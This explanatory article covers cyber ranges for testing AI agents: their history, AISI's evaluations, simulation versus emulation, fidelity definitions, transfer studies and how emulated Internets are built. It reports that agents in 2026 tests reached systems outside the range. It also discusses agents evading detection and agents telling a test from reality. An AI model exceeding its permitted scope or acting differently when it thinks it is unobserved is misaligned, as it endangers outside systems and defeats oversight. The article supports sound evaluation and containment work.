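# Internet-equivalent cyber ranges for testing AI agents without exposing production systems

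## What a cyber range is and why AI agents are tested in one

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines that imitates a real network, so that people can practise attacks and defences, and make mistakes, without harming anyone outside it. Armed forces, universities and companies use ranges to train staff and test security products. Most recently, researchers have begun using them to test AI agents, which are language models or other learned policies that take actions step by step toward a goal. The researchers mainly want to find out how much of a real break-in a model could carry out by itself. They cannot safely test this on a production system, meaning a live system that people or organisations depend on.

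*Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, defines a range as having two parts. One represents an organisation's local network, with its tools and applications. The other represents the Internet around it, with background traffic and working copies of services such as web pages and email. The equipment may be real, virtual or a mixture, and ranges vary in size from a stand-alone set-up in one school to those that users can reach from anywhere in the world.

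A sandbox only confines a program, though people sometimes use the word for a cyber range. When OpenAI's coding agent runs in the cloud, for example, it works in an isolated environment with network access off by default, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety document for that model. Unlike a sandbox, a range has to contain things for the agent to attack: machines with weaknesses, user accounts, files, and paths from one machine to the next. Testers often want both, because the machine on which the agent runs its commands also needs to be confined.

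A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise in which a player tries to find a hidden string, the flag, usually by breaking into a single vulnerable server. A range can also contain flags, but the player has to work across a network to reach them.

A staging copy is a duplicate of a company's system, on which its engineers try out changes before release. It can look a lot like a range, but engineers build it to check that updates work and may leave it connected to real accounts or services, so an attack on it could do real harm. Good staging copies are also scarce. Ghanem (2025) remarked that keeping a copy up to date takes engineering time that most teams would rather spend on securing the real system. The remark comes from *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

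### The parts of a range

Many modern ranges consist largely of virtual machines, which are complete computers in software, each with its own operating system. A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server and divides the hardware among them. A container is lighter. It packages a program with the files it needs but uses the core of its host's operating system, so a container on a Linux host cannot stand in for a full Windows machine.

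Designers then divide the machines into subnets, groups of network addresses whose machines can reach one another directly. Routing passes traffic from one network to another, and a firewall is a device or program that blocks traffic its rules do not allow. The domain name system translates the names people type into the numerical addresses machines use. Many company networks also have Active Directory, Microsoft's central register of users, computers and permissions. Attackers prize it because controlling it usually gives them control of most of the network. In an exercise, the attackers form the red team and the defenders the blue team. An AI agent can play on either team, but in the tests described here it attacks.

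### From an imitation air base to the National Cyber Range

In 1998 MIT Lincoln Laboratory built an early network of this kind for DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA wanted to compare intrusion detection systems, programs that watch machines and networks for signs of attack, and to count both their hits and their false alarms. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe two plans they dropped. The first was to attack selected parts of a working network and record the traffic, but that would have released private information and could have damaged systems or stopped important work. The second was to remove the private details from recorded traffic and then insert attacks, but somebody would have had to examine every email, file transfer and browser session.

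So the team built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base and the Internet outside it. Modified operating systems made a few real machines appear to be thousands. Scripted users acting as secretaries, programmers and managers sent mail, browsed the web and edited documents. The team had cut the network off from the Internet for security, so they loaded it with pages that a program had already collected from thousands of real websites. At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks that had also appeared in their training data. They missed roughly half of the new remote break-ins and service-disrupting attacks.

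The 1999 round added Windows NT machines, stealthier attacks and attacks from inside the base. It also exposed a limit of giving participants recordings, which suit detectors that only monitor passively. A detector that queries a suspicious machine, or changes a firewall rule in response to an alert, needs a live network to act on. An AI agent needs one too, because each command it runs changes what it observes next.

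In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann present the successor, LARIAT (the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed), as a way for other laboratories to run such tests live on their own premises. The user picks a profile of background traffic and a schedule of attacks. The software clears away the remains of earlier tests, starts the traffic, launches the attacks on time, and then searches the attacker's logs and the victim machine for evidence that each attack worked. Finally, it undoes the changes so the next test starts from the same state. Haines and colleagues had learned the value of this automation in 1999, when attacks failed and machines crashed for reasons that were hard to predict, and cleaning up took far more work than they had expected.

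Emulab, at the University of Utah, served research on networks and distributed systems in general, not research on attacks in particular. *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (White, Lepreau and colleagues, 2002) sets out the goal of combining simulation, which computes what a network would do, emulation, which runs real software over controlled links, and live networks in one facility. A researcher specified a network, and the control software configured a shared cluster of computers to match.

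The builders of the DETER testbed, at the University of Southern California and Berkeley, adapted the Emulab software for security experiments. Benzel, Braden and colleagues write in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* that its purpose was repeatable, medium-scale experiments, especially ones with malicious code. DETER went live in March 2004 and grew to several hundred machines; ISI, the Californian institute that ran it, called it a "mini-Internet". Unlike most operators of shared computing facilities, DETER's operators had to worry as much about a worm getting out as about intruders getting in, so they ran experiments on a physically separate network with no route to the outside, with firewalls as a second barrier.

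DARPA developed the US National Cyber Range between about 2009 and 2012, and ISI joined the project with lessons from DETER. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center took over the range in October 2012. The military used it to test defences and cyber weapons, analyse malware, train units and rehearse missions. *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2015) gave as the first reason for the range that some tests "cannot or should not occur on open operational networks". Another reason was speed. DARPA's *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) stressed how fast staff could switch the range from one network to another, and Tamburello wrote that the range cut weeks or months to hours or days. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* says the facility could reach 40,000 nodes, including a detailed imitation of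 the public Internet, and host four tests at once at different levels of secrecy. Staff wiped the equipment after each event so that the next user could have it.

### How an AI agent works in a range

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns that text into action. It first gives the model the goal, the available tools, and the scope, meaning the targets and actions that the exercise permits. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the machines on its subnet. The scaffold runs the command on a machine inside the range and returns the output. The model reads the output and chooses another command, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. One complete attempt is called a run.

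Runs can be long; in April 2026 AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each run on its ranges. Between commands, the scaffold may add a standard prompt, such as an instruction to try the next best step. Ghanem described sessions in which a human expert gives hints in place of that prompt, to get a rough sense of how close a model is to solving a task it cannot yet finish alone. AISI's ranges at that time started the agent with a foothold in the network. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways to get one, and that AISI cared more about what an agent could do afterwards.

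The attacks of 1998 were mostly scripts, and their writers knew in advance what each would do. An agent chooses its next command based on what it has just read and may try something nobody planned for, which makes a range for agents harder to build. A wrong guess has to fail as it would on a real network, and a password the agent finds in a forgotten file has to open the account it belongs to.

### Why AISI moved on from capture-the-flag challenges

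AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, so it wanted tests that a computer could grade. Capture-the-flag challenges fit well because grading them only requires comparing two strings. Public challenges also come with human results for comparison, since hundreds of people have tried them and the organisers have recorded how long the first solution took. But those people also post their solutions online. AISI commissioned its own challenges from early on, and later made a point of collecting human results for those too. It also found pass-or-fail grading too crude, so it began scoring intermediate checkpoints and analysing logs to find where agents got stuck.

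Ghanem's larger complaint was about what the challenges left out. Most of them run on Linux servers, while an attacker on a company network meets Windows machines and, in some industries, specialised control systems. Their networks are flat, with a handful of containers that can all see each other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false leads and little slow reconnaissance because competition players find such work boring. Ghanem thought this work was worth testing because models and humans are likely to differ on it. Finding a string also shows little about whether an agent could get stolen data out or cause physical effects. Few challenges include good defensive monitoring, although Ghanem said an agent's ability to avoid detection was "probably the first thing that I want to check".

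Ghanem granted that these gaps aren't inherent in the format, and attributed them to habit and the infrastructure people normally use for challenges. A designer could add a monitor or decoy machines to a challenge, or port it to Windows. AISI chose to build new environments instead of patching old ones.

Buying a ready-made range did not work either. The biggest market for ranges is training people, and a training range is often built to demonstrate one particular weakness. It limits what the player can do and contains little that would confuse them. An attack on a company network is much more open-ended, and a chain of successful steps may lead nowhere. Other available ranges dated from the early 2020s, when people wanted to test agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Ghanem thinks those ranges were fitted too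 closely to the abilities of those agents. Language-model agents run into different difficulties, and builders have to put more work into realism to expose those difficulties.

Ghanem had a related objection to ranges that software assembles from a stock of weaknesses. These can offer many routes through a network but seldom a coherent story, in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network is laid out. Ghanem suspected that the people with the skills to build something better had not done so because they were busy defending real networks, and thought that was probably a good thing.

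The talk was based on experience and offered no measurements, but later results support a good part of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges in April 2026, when a year earlier no model could complete any. On *The Last Ones*, a 32-step imitation of an attack on a company network, the same model finished 3 runs out of 10 and completed 22 steps on average, which could not have been predicted from its score on the challenges. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai also concluded that public benchmarks test skills one at a time and typically do not require an agent to get in from outside and then spread from machine to machine. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told reporters for Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing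 existing tests* (2026) that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, though Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and has reason to advertise this.

AISI's move to ranges had delivered less on monitoring by then. The ranges of April 2026 had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests largely did not measure the ability that Ghanem most wanted to check. Some of the Fudan ranges do include decoy machines and defensive software. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that useful tests now probably need human or automated defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost considerably more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

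### Realism against separation

More realism usually means more connections, more real software and more freedom for the agent. Each of these makes it harder to guarantee that nothing in the range can harm anyone outside it. Benzel and colleagues faced this problem early, when they designed DETER. They wanted containment, fidelity to the real Internet and remote access for researchers, and admitted that such goals sometimes conflict.

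Some of the same researchers later argued against complete containment. In *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues pointed out that it makes an experiment hard to set up, observe and control, and that it is hard to guarantee because equipment failures and design mistakes open paths nobody foresaw. They proposed matching the containment to the experiment. The testbed can be more open if, for example, a test worm can spread only under conditions the experimenter controls, but it has to provide all the constraints if nobody can predict what the experiment will do.

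An AI agent is close to that second case. It can be told where to stop, but instructions don't reliably control its behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI described a test in which AISI had given agents live Internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could and could not use the open Internet. This was one of several tests in 2026 in which agents reached systems outside the range.

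## Simulation, emulation and what it means to be equivalent to the Internet

A simulated range is the easiest kind to keep separate from live systems because a program only calculates what each attack would do, so no real attack can happen. Many environments for training AI agents work this way. Others run real operating systems that an agent can break into. The choice affects how fast a test runs, what it costs and what the agent can try.

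### What runs as real software

In a simulation, a machine is a record in a program's memory, and breaking into it means changing that record. In an emulation, it is a virtual machine, and the agent has to run a real tool against it. A hybrid combines the two in one network, as Emulab was designed to do.

| | What runs as real software | Speed and cost | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the simulator | Thousands of attempts in minutes on one computer | Actions that the simulator's authors wrote in |
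| Emulation | Operating systems and services on virtual machines | Real time, plus a reset after each attempt; much labour to set up | Anything the installed software allows |
| Hybrid | Some machines or services; a program computes the rest | In between, depending on the mixture | Anything on the real machines, listed actions elsewhere |
| Live network | Everything | Real time, with no clean reset | Anything, including harm to outsiders |

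*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) measures how much time simulation saves. Its system, CyGIL, pairs an emulated network of Windows and Linux machines with a simulator of the same network. An attacking agent started on one compromised machine and learned by trial and error to take over the Active Directory server, which took at least six steps. Learning the best route took 6 to 26 minutes in the simulator and 7 to 20 days in the emulation, mainly because every command there ran in real time and the software had to reset the network after each attempt.

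Nobody wrote this simulator's rules by hand. The software derived them from logs of the emulated network by counting what had followed each action. If the agent took action a after observing o, the simulator returned the new observation o′ with probability

P(o′ | o, a) = (times o′ followed a in o) ÷ (times the agent took a in o)

Collecting enough logs was the slow part. Ten days of random actions were not enough. The logs of a full training session were, but producing them meant first training an agent in the emulation for days. The team therefore alternated between emulation and simulation. It trained an agent for 35.5 hours in the emulation, half an hour in a simulator built from those logs, about another hour in the emulation to fill the gaps, and four minutes in the rebuilt simulator. The resulting agent took the best route in all 50 test runs in the emulation. This is good evidence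 that the method works on that network, though the team built the simulator from the same network on which it tested the agent.

CyGIL's agent could move from one version to the other because both offered the same actions. Most simulators simplify the actions. Li and colleagues note that a human attacker may choose among more than ten ways of exploring a network, each of which works only under certain conditions, while many simulators offer a single action called "network discovery". An agent that has learned when to use that action still hasn't learned which tool to run. Simulators are even more limiting for a language model, because it can type any command but the simulator can respond only to those its developers anticipated.

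Emulation avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oak Ridge, 2024) estimates that building an experimental environment from scratch may take a year or more, and that the result may still be too unrealistic to produce agents that work on a real network. The paper calls for shared environments with both a simulation for training and an emulation for checking.

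### Two definitions of equivalence

Builders often describe their environments as "high-fidelity", and some of these environments run no real operating system. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to quantify fidelity. Someone who uses the term might be making either of two claims.

One is about equal scores. Let R be the range, E the real environment, a the agent and M a measure of one run, such as 1 if the agent reaches a certain file and 0 if it doesn't. Then R matches E for a and M, to within ε, if

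| expected M(a, R) − expected M(a, E) | ≤ ε

The expected value is the number the average approaches over more and more runs. For the measure above, this is the success rate, so ε = 0.05 allows a difference of five percentage points.

This claim covers one agent and one measure, so a tester who changes either has to check again. ε can also be small even when the range is a poor match for E. Easier passwords in the range may offset missing clues, or the agent may be so weak that it scores zero everywhere, in which case almost any range would give a small ε. Measuring ε also requires running the agent in E, which the range was meant to avoid. Researchers therefore often use an emulation in place of E when they test a simulation.

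The other claim is indistinguishability: the agent cannot tell R from E with the tests it can afford. Give it a limited number of commands and a limited amount of time, and let T be any procedure within that budget that ends with the answer "real" or "range". R is indistinguishable from E, to within δ, if for every such T

| probability that T answers "real" in R − probability that T answers "real" in E | ≤ δ

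Cryptographers use definitions of this form. The budget is essential, because an agent with unlimited time could probably find some difference in any range.

An agent can score the same in a range as on the real network even if the range is easy to recognise. Suppose an agent has to look up a program's manual on the maker's website, then use what it reads to get into a company server. The range contains exact copies of the server and the manual, but no other websites. The agent succeeds in 60% of runs both in the range and on the real network, so ε is zero for this agent and this measure. The agent could tell the two apart by requesting any newspaper's front page, which would return an error in the range and the day's news outside, but it never makes such a request.

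Conversely, if the range is indistinguishable from the Internet to within δ, the agent's expected scores on the two are equal to within δ, provided that M lies between 0 and 1, depends only on what the agent saw and did, and takes little enough computation for the agent to work out. If the expected scores differed by more than δ, the agent could distinguish the two by more than δ by doing the task, computing M and answering "real" with probability M. This doesn't hold for measures that depend on events the agent can't see, such as whether an analyst in another building noticed an alarm.

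MITRE's *CyberLayer*, a promotional page for a simulation platform, makes the stronger kind of claim, calling the product "often indistinguishable from operating on actual networks". The claim can't be checked because the page doesn't specify an agent, budget or test. Equal scores are usually enough for measuring what an agent can do. Indistinguishability matters if the agent would behave differently once it noticed it was being tested.

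### Floyd and Paxson's argument

In *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet*, Floyd and Paxson (2001) gave three reasons to doubt that anyone can imitate the Internet as a whole. An earlier version was called *Why We Don't Know How To Simulate The Internet*. Both worked on network protocols, and Floyd used simulations throughout her work, but they wanted researchers to stop claiming too much for simulations.

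Their first premise is that the Internet is too varied for there to be a typical version to copy. The Internet Protocol lets very different networks exchange traffic, but it does not make them behave alike. Some links of the time carried hundreds of bytes a second and others millions of times more. Traffic between two machines often took one route out and another back. A scanning tool could distinguish more than 400 implementations and versions of TCP, the protocol that most Internet traffic used, by their quirks.

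Replaying recorded traffic doesn't reproduce how senders would behave on a different network. Senders slow down when they detect congestion, so the timing of recorded packets reflects network conditions during the recording. The same packets look plausible when replayed on another network, but their timing is wrong. Floyd and Paxson recommended recording what users and programs were trying to send and letting the simulated network determine the timing.

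The second premise is the Internet's size, which was about 100 million computers at the end of 2000. Even if only a tiny fraction behaved oddly, that meant thousands of machines, and events too rare to appear in a small test happened somewhere all the time. Methods that worked for a few hundred machines could also fail at that scale.

The third premise is constant change, and measurements from the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory illustrate it. Web traffic there doubled every seven to eight weeks for two years, so any forecast from before 1993 was useless by 1994. Even statistics that should have been stable changed. The median file transfer fell from 4,500 bytes in October 1992 to 2,100 bytes five months later, with tens of thousands of transfers in each sample.

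From these premises Floyd and Paxson concluded that no single set of simulated scenarios can show that a protocol will work well on the future Internet. They particularly distrusted results such as "protocol A performed 23% better than protocol B", because a small change to the model might reverse them. They suggested varying the conditions widely, often by factors of ten, to see which results survive. They also suggested building on the few regularities that measurements had confirmed in many places, such as the daily rhythm of human activity and the minimum delays set by geography. A signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to get from New York to Paris, however good the equipment.

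A protocol has to work for everybody. A range has to work for one agent during one run, and that weakens the premises unevenly.

A range only has to answer the requests an agent makes, so the Internet's size is much less of an obstacle. Testing an agent that contacts 200 addresses doesn't require 100 million machines. But the agent chooses those addresses, and a language model may request any page it has read about. Builders can prepare responses to the likely requests and accept that some others will reveal to the agent that it is in a range. If the agent only needs to score the same as it would on the Internet, only the requests that affect the outcome matter.

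A range still needs variety, though on a smaller scale. The agent can also use the scanning tools that identify software by its quirks, and fifty supposedly unrelated servers with identical quirks would look suspicious. The agent can check the regularities that help a builder, too. For example, if a server supposedly in Paris answers New York in two milliseconds, the agent can tell that the location is false. Congestion, which took up much of Floyd and Paxson's paper, probably matters less, since few attacks on a company network depend on packet loss.

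Copied websites go out of date, so an agent that knows of later events, or expects a page to change hourly, could notice that they are copies. Test scores also become outdated, though more slowly, because companies replace the software whose weaknesses determined the results.

### How agents fare when they leave the simulator

Research on agents trained by reinforcement learning provides the best evidence on these questions, because many of those agents learn in a simulator and then have to work somewhere else. CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is one of the most widely used environments for this. In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) describe how it stores each host as a record of its operating system, patches, running processes, open connections, users and passwords. In the simulator, they defined each action as a set of conditions and the changes that follow if those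 conditions hold. In the emulator, the same action is a command that a real security tool runs on a virtual machine. They made the simulator track details down to single files and connections, to reduce the chance that an attack would succeed there but fail on a real machine.

Standen and colleagues' first experiment used three machines, one of them the attacker's. The agent could take eight kinds of action and needed at least seven steps to gain full control of a Windows server. The researchers trained 21 agents in the simulator until each succeeded within ten steps, then ran each one ten times in the emulator. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 emulator runs, or 66%.

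Results varied widely around that average. Almost half the agents succeeded every time, and four never did, so ε was about 0 for some agents and about 1 for others on the same simulator and task. One failed agent never issued the command that would have routed its attack around a firewall. Standen and colleagues thought it had probably learned to rely on a quirk in the simulator's observations that was absent from the emulator's. They attributed some of the intermittent failures to the ordinary unreliability of attack tools, and planned to use the consistent failures to correct the simulator.

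The CAGE challenges are public contests that run on CybORG's simulator. They are organised by TTCP, a defence research programme of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first contest to August 2021. The fourth, in 2024, has five defending agents, each responsible for part of a company network and unable to see all of it. They can restore a host, cut off part of the network or plant decoys. An episode lasts 500 steps.

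In these contests a defender "restores" a host by changing its record. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that agents in the second challenge lacked many of the actions available to human defenders. *CybORG++* (2024) provides a debugged version of that challenge, so some earlier scores may partly reflect bugs in the original.

Language models have done poorly in the fourth challenge. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, found that models acting alone could not sustain a multi-stage attack against its defenders. They also cite an earlier test in which teams of language-model defenders averaged −2,547 points, against −493 for defenders trained by reinforcement learning. The attacking models had at most 70 billion parameters, small for 2026, and much stronger models have completed long attacks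 on AISI's emulated networks. Those networks had no active defenders, so comparing the two sets of attacks doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the simulator.

Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the defender a more realistic view of the network. In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier simulators let defenders read the network's true state, as if they had a perfect detector. Cyberwheel represents the network as a graph whose nodes are hosts, subnets and routers, and each host has a list of services and known weaknesses. When an attacker acts, the simulator produces an alert, but the defender sees only the output of simulated detectors, which may pass the alert on, drop it, distort it or add false ones.

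The attacker's moves come from a public library of small test attacks, each with real commands. In the simulator, a move only has to match the target's operating system, the stage of the attack and a weakness on the target. For the emulated version, Oesch and colleagues designed software that sends commands to virtual machines and converts their logs into the format the agent was trained on. In 2024 they still listed transferring trained agents to the emulator as future work.

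Saika and colleagues trained attackers in Cyberwheel and moved them to other simulators without further training. An attacker that used hand-written rules to translate observations and actions won 99.1% of its games in Cyberwheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame, a simulator with a fairly similar design. When they added a neural network that made observations from the two simulators look alike, the win rates became 60.5% and 45.2%. The gap shrank from 51.7 points to 15.3 because the attacker got worse in Cyberwheel, while doing no better in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues present the smaller gap as evidence that the attacker had learned something more general, and anyone who judges a range by ε alone could make the same mistake.

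The network did make a difference in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator with a much less similar design. The attacker won all 20 games with the network and none without it. For virtual machines, Saika and colleagues report how closely the transferred attackers' choices resembled those of attackers trained for that setting, and leave full results to later work.

### The incident-response study of September 2026

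Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defensive agents in a simulator and then tested them in a range of 37 virtual machines. By their count, earlier studies that went beyond simulation used fewer than ten machines. The range ran on Crate, a Swedish Defence Research Agency platform, and most of its machines ran Windows. It imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated staff emailed each other, opened files and logged in to other machines, while a monitoring program collected alerts.

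The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its actions using learned models and fixed rules. It started on a log server and had two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals unopposed. In its "Guided" setting, it ignored machines off the fastest path to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available.

Every 30 seconds the software checked for new alerts, and if there were any, the defender could wait, switch off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of each step was

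(C + I for every machine the attacker controlled) + (A for every machine switched off) + (A/2 for every machine blocked)

The payroll server therefore carried a penalty of 7 points per step if Lore controlled it, 5 if the defender had switched it off and 2.5 if the defender had blocked it.

Two of the defenders had trained on 2 million simulated steps with varied attackers, starting points and network layouts. They represented the network as a set of machines and relations instead of a list of fixed length, so they could still work when the team removed a machine. They differed only in that one trained on perfect alerts, while the other's alerts included 1% false alarms and 1% misses for each type of attack step. Nyberg and colleagues compared them with a fixed rule that acted on every alert and with a defender that did nothing. They also asked five people with experience of log analysis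 to defend the network, always with simulated staff present. The results come from 134 two-hour runs, about 30 for each automated defender.

| Mean total cost (lower is better) | Guided, no staff | Guided, staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
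| Learned, noisy alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their learned agents did better overall than the fixed rule. That is true of the agent trained on noisy alerts, but the one trained on perfect alerts lost more points than the rule in all four conditions. It was good at stopping Lore. With Exploratory attacks and staff present, it lost 1,815 points to the attacks, nearly matching the human operators' 1,806. But it lost 12,456 points by switching off and blocking machines, while the humans lost 1,069 that way.

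Against Guided attacks, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender and about the same as the humans. Lore took few valuable machines in that setting, so most defensive action did more harm than the attack. This result depends on how the scoring weighs downtime against intrusion. With staff present, intrusions would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the noise-trained agent to break even with doing nothing. Without staff, about 1.25 times as much would be enough.

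False alarms explain much of this. When the team ran the range with no attacker, false alerts for each type of attack step appeared in 1.7% of time steps without staff and 3.3% with staff, whereas the agents had trained on rates of 0% and 1%. Adding staff roughly doubled the cost of all three active defenders against Guided attacks. Removing up to three machines from the network made no significant difference. For these agents, a realistic rate of false alarms mattered more than an exact copy of the network's layout. The study reports no simulator scores to compare with those from the range, so it does not yield a value for ε.

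Other differences between the simulator and the range emerged only during the work. A defender's command always succeeded in the simulator, but in the range it sometimes failed because the monitoring program's queue was full. The first version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring server, so the defender could not see what happened there next. The simulated staff could at first turn machines on, as real staff can, and kept restarting those the defender had shut down.

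Two mistakes affected the whole evaluation. First, nobody had installed the monitoring software on the machine where Lore started, so the defenders could not see that machine or shut it down. Lore could therefore always keep scanning in the range, whereas a defender in the simulator could shut the attacker out completely. Second, a fault in translating alerts meant the defenders never saw attack steps that connected to other subnets. These mistakes make it harder to tell how much of the agents' poor performance came from what they had learned in the simulator.

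The team caught another error in time. For several rounds, a fault made Lore attack very little, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake when they added the defender that did nothing and it did very well. After that, they started each day with an undefended run to check that the attacker still worked.

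## Building an Internet inside the range

Nyberg and colleagues tested their defenders in a range that imitated a single organisation. Many tasks for AI agents also need an emulated Internet outside the organisation, where the agent can read a manual, download a tool or send a file. Builders assemble it in layers, starting with addresses and routes, then adding names and certificates, and finally websites, mail and other traffic. They can do most of this work with free tools.

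### Addresses, routes and delays

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems. Each is a network or group of networks run by one operator, such as a university or telephone company, and has its own number and blocks of addresses. A university's system handles only its own traffic, while a transit system also carries traffic for others. Many systems connect at Internet exchanges, where a large switch joins the routers of different operators.

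The SEED Internet Emulator, an open-source Python library, provides a building block for each of these things. *The SEED Internet Emulator and Its Applications in Cybersecurity Education* (Du and Zeng, 2022) shows how a few lines of code create an autonomous system, give it a router and some hosts, and attach the router to an exchange. Du and Zeng first used configuration files but gave them up when the files became too large to manage. In a program, a simple loop can create a thousand machines that differ slightly. SEED turns the finished program into files for Docker, a common system for running containers, and each router or host becomes one container.

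Services such as name servers go in separate layers. The builder gives each server a label and assigns the label to a machine only at the end, so the same set of servers can move to a different network. *ChainSEED* (Jin, Du and Feng, 2026) used this feature to run whole cryptocurrency networks on SEED, including one with 800 Ethereum nodes on a single large server.

Routers learn where to send packets by exchanging messages, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) between autonomous systems. Each system announces the address blocks it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on if their business arrangements allow it. Routers within one system often use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), which calculates the shortest path across a shared map of the system. SEED's routers run real routing software for both protocols.

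Kathará, from Roma Tre University in Italy, works in a similar way but defines a network in a folder of text files. It runs each device in its own container, connects the containers through virtual local networks, and includes ready-made containers for routers and name servers (Roma Tre, *Kathará*). In *Recreating a Real-World BGP Hijack with the Kathará Network Emulator*, Linkletter (2026) used four routers, each representing one autonomous system, to reproduce the accidental hijack of YouTube's traffic in February 2008. The Pakistani government had ordered providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom mistakenly announced some of YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block of addresses, so traffic for YouTube went to Pakistan and stopped there.

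Real routing takes a lot of memory. Du and Zeng measured networks of up to 1,000 autonomous systems, with one router in each and no other machines, and fitted this formula for x systems:

memory in megabytes = 0.1782x² + 33.06x + 10.57

Each new system adds about 33 megabytes of memory for its router and connections. Memory use also includes a term that grows with the square of the number of systems, which Du and Zeng attribute to the routing tables, since every router has to store routes to all the others. By this formula, 100 systems need about 5 gigabytes and 700 need about 110, close to the limit of their 128-gigabyte server. The processors were less than 1% busy even with 600 systems. *Reproducible Research in Network Modeling* (2026) notes that Kathará can spread a larger network over several servers.

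A builder could avoid this expense by leaving out the routers and fixing the delay and loss between each pair of machines. Jin and colleagues object that this does not capture how routing decisions cause and resolve delays and disconnections. That matters when the agent's task is about the network itself. One such test is NIKA, which Roma Tre lists among the tools that work with Kathará. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) describes its 640 incidents, in which an agent has to find out what has gone wrong. Fixed delays would probably be enough for an agent that only has to fetch a web page.

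Emulated links also start out too fast. In Linkletter's first test, a packet and its reply took about a millisecond to travel between two directly connected routers, far less than they would take between continents. Linux's Traffic Control tool can delay or drop packets, but the builder has to choose the delays and loss rates. *GreyBox*, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, calculates delays from the distances between its routers' real-world locations. It runs 69 backbone routers on one computer, and each announces large blocks of addresses that belong roughly to its part of the world. *Oscilloscope* (2023), a study of how to detect accidents and attacks like the one in 2008, instead took links, delays and business relationships from measurements of the real Internet. This is more accurate, but the emulator could not run the full measured network on a single server.

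### Names and certificates

Most machines send name lookups to a resolver, a server that their company or Internet provider runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for an ending such as .com. Those refer it to the server for the specific domain. An emulated Internet therefore needs name servers at all these levels.

SEED offers DNS servers as a component. *TopGen*, the companion to GreyBox that supplies its websites and other services, uses a single DNS program that gives different answers depending on which address received the query. It also answers at 8.8.8.8, the address of Google's public resolver, because many machines use that resolver. The imitation root servers must also correctly handle queries for names that do not exist. These are the vast majority of queries to the real root, according to *Root Server Local* (2020)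 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards.

Encrypted websites also need certificates. A certificate authority signs each one to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain name, and each computer has a list of authorities it trusts. No trusted authority should sign a certificate for a copy of somebody else's website, so the range needs its own authority. TopGen creates one and signs a certificate for every site it copies. The builder then has to add that authority to the trusted list on every machine in the range. Some programs keep their own lists, and if the builder doesn't update those too, the agent's tools will fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

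### Websites, mail, software and search

TopGen copies the websites on a list, along with everything a browser needs to display them. Copying can take several weeks, though Wikipedia's main page and the pages around it take only about 15 minutes. One web server inside the range then serves all the copied sites at their addresses. The builder also lists mail domains and accounts, and TopGen sets up real mail software so that users can email each other.

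Search is harder to copy. A copied search page includes the search box but not the search company's servers, which produce the results. A search engine inside the range therefore needs a new index of the pages the range holds, and it can find only those pages.

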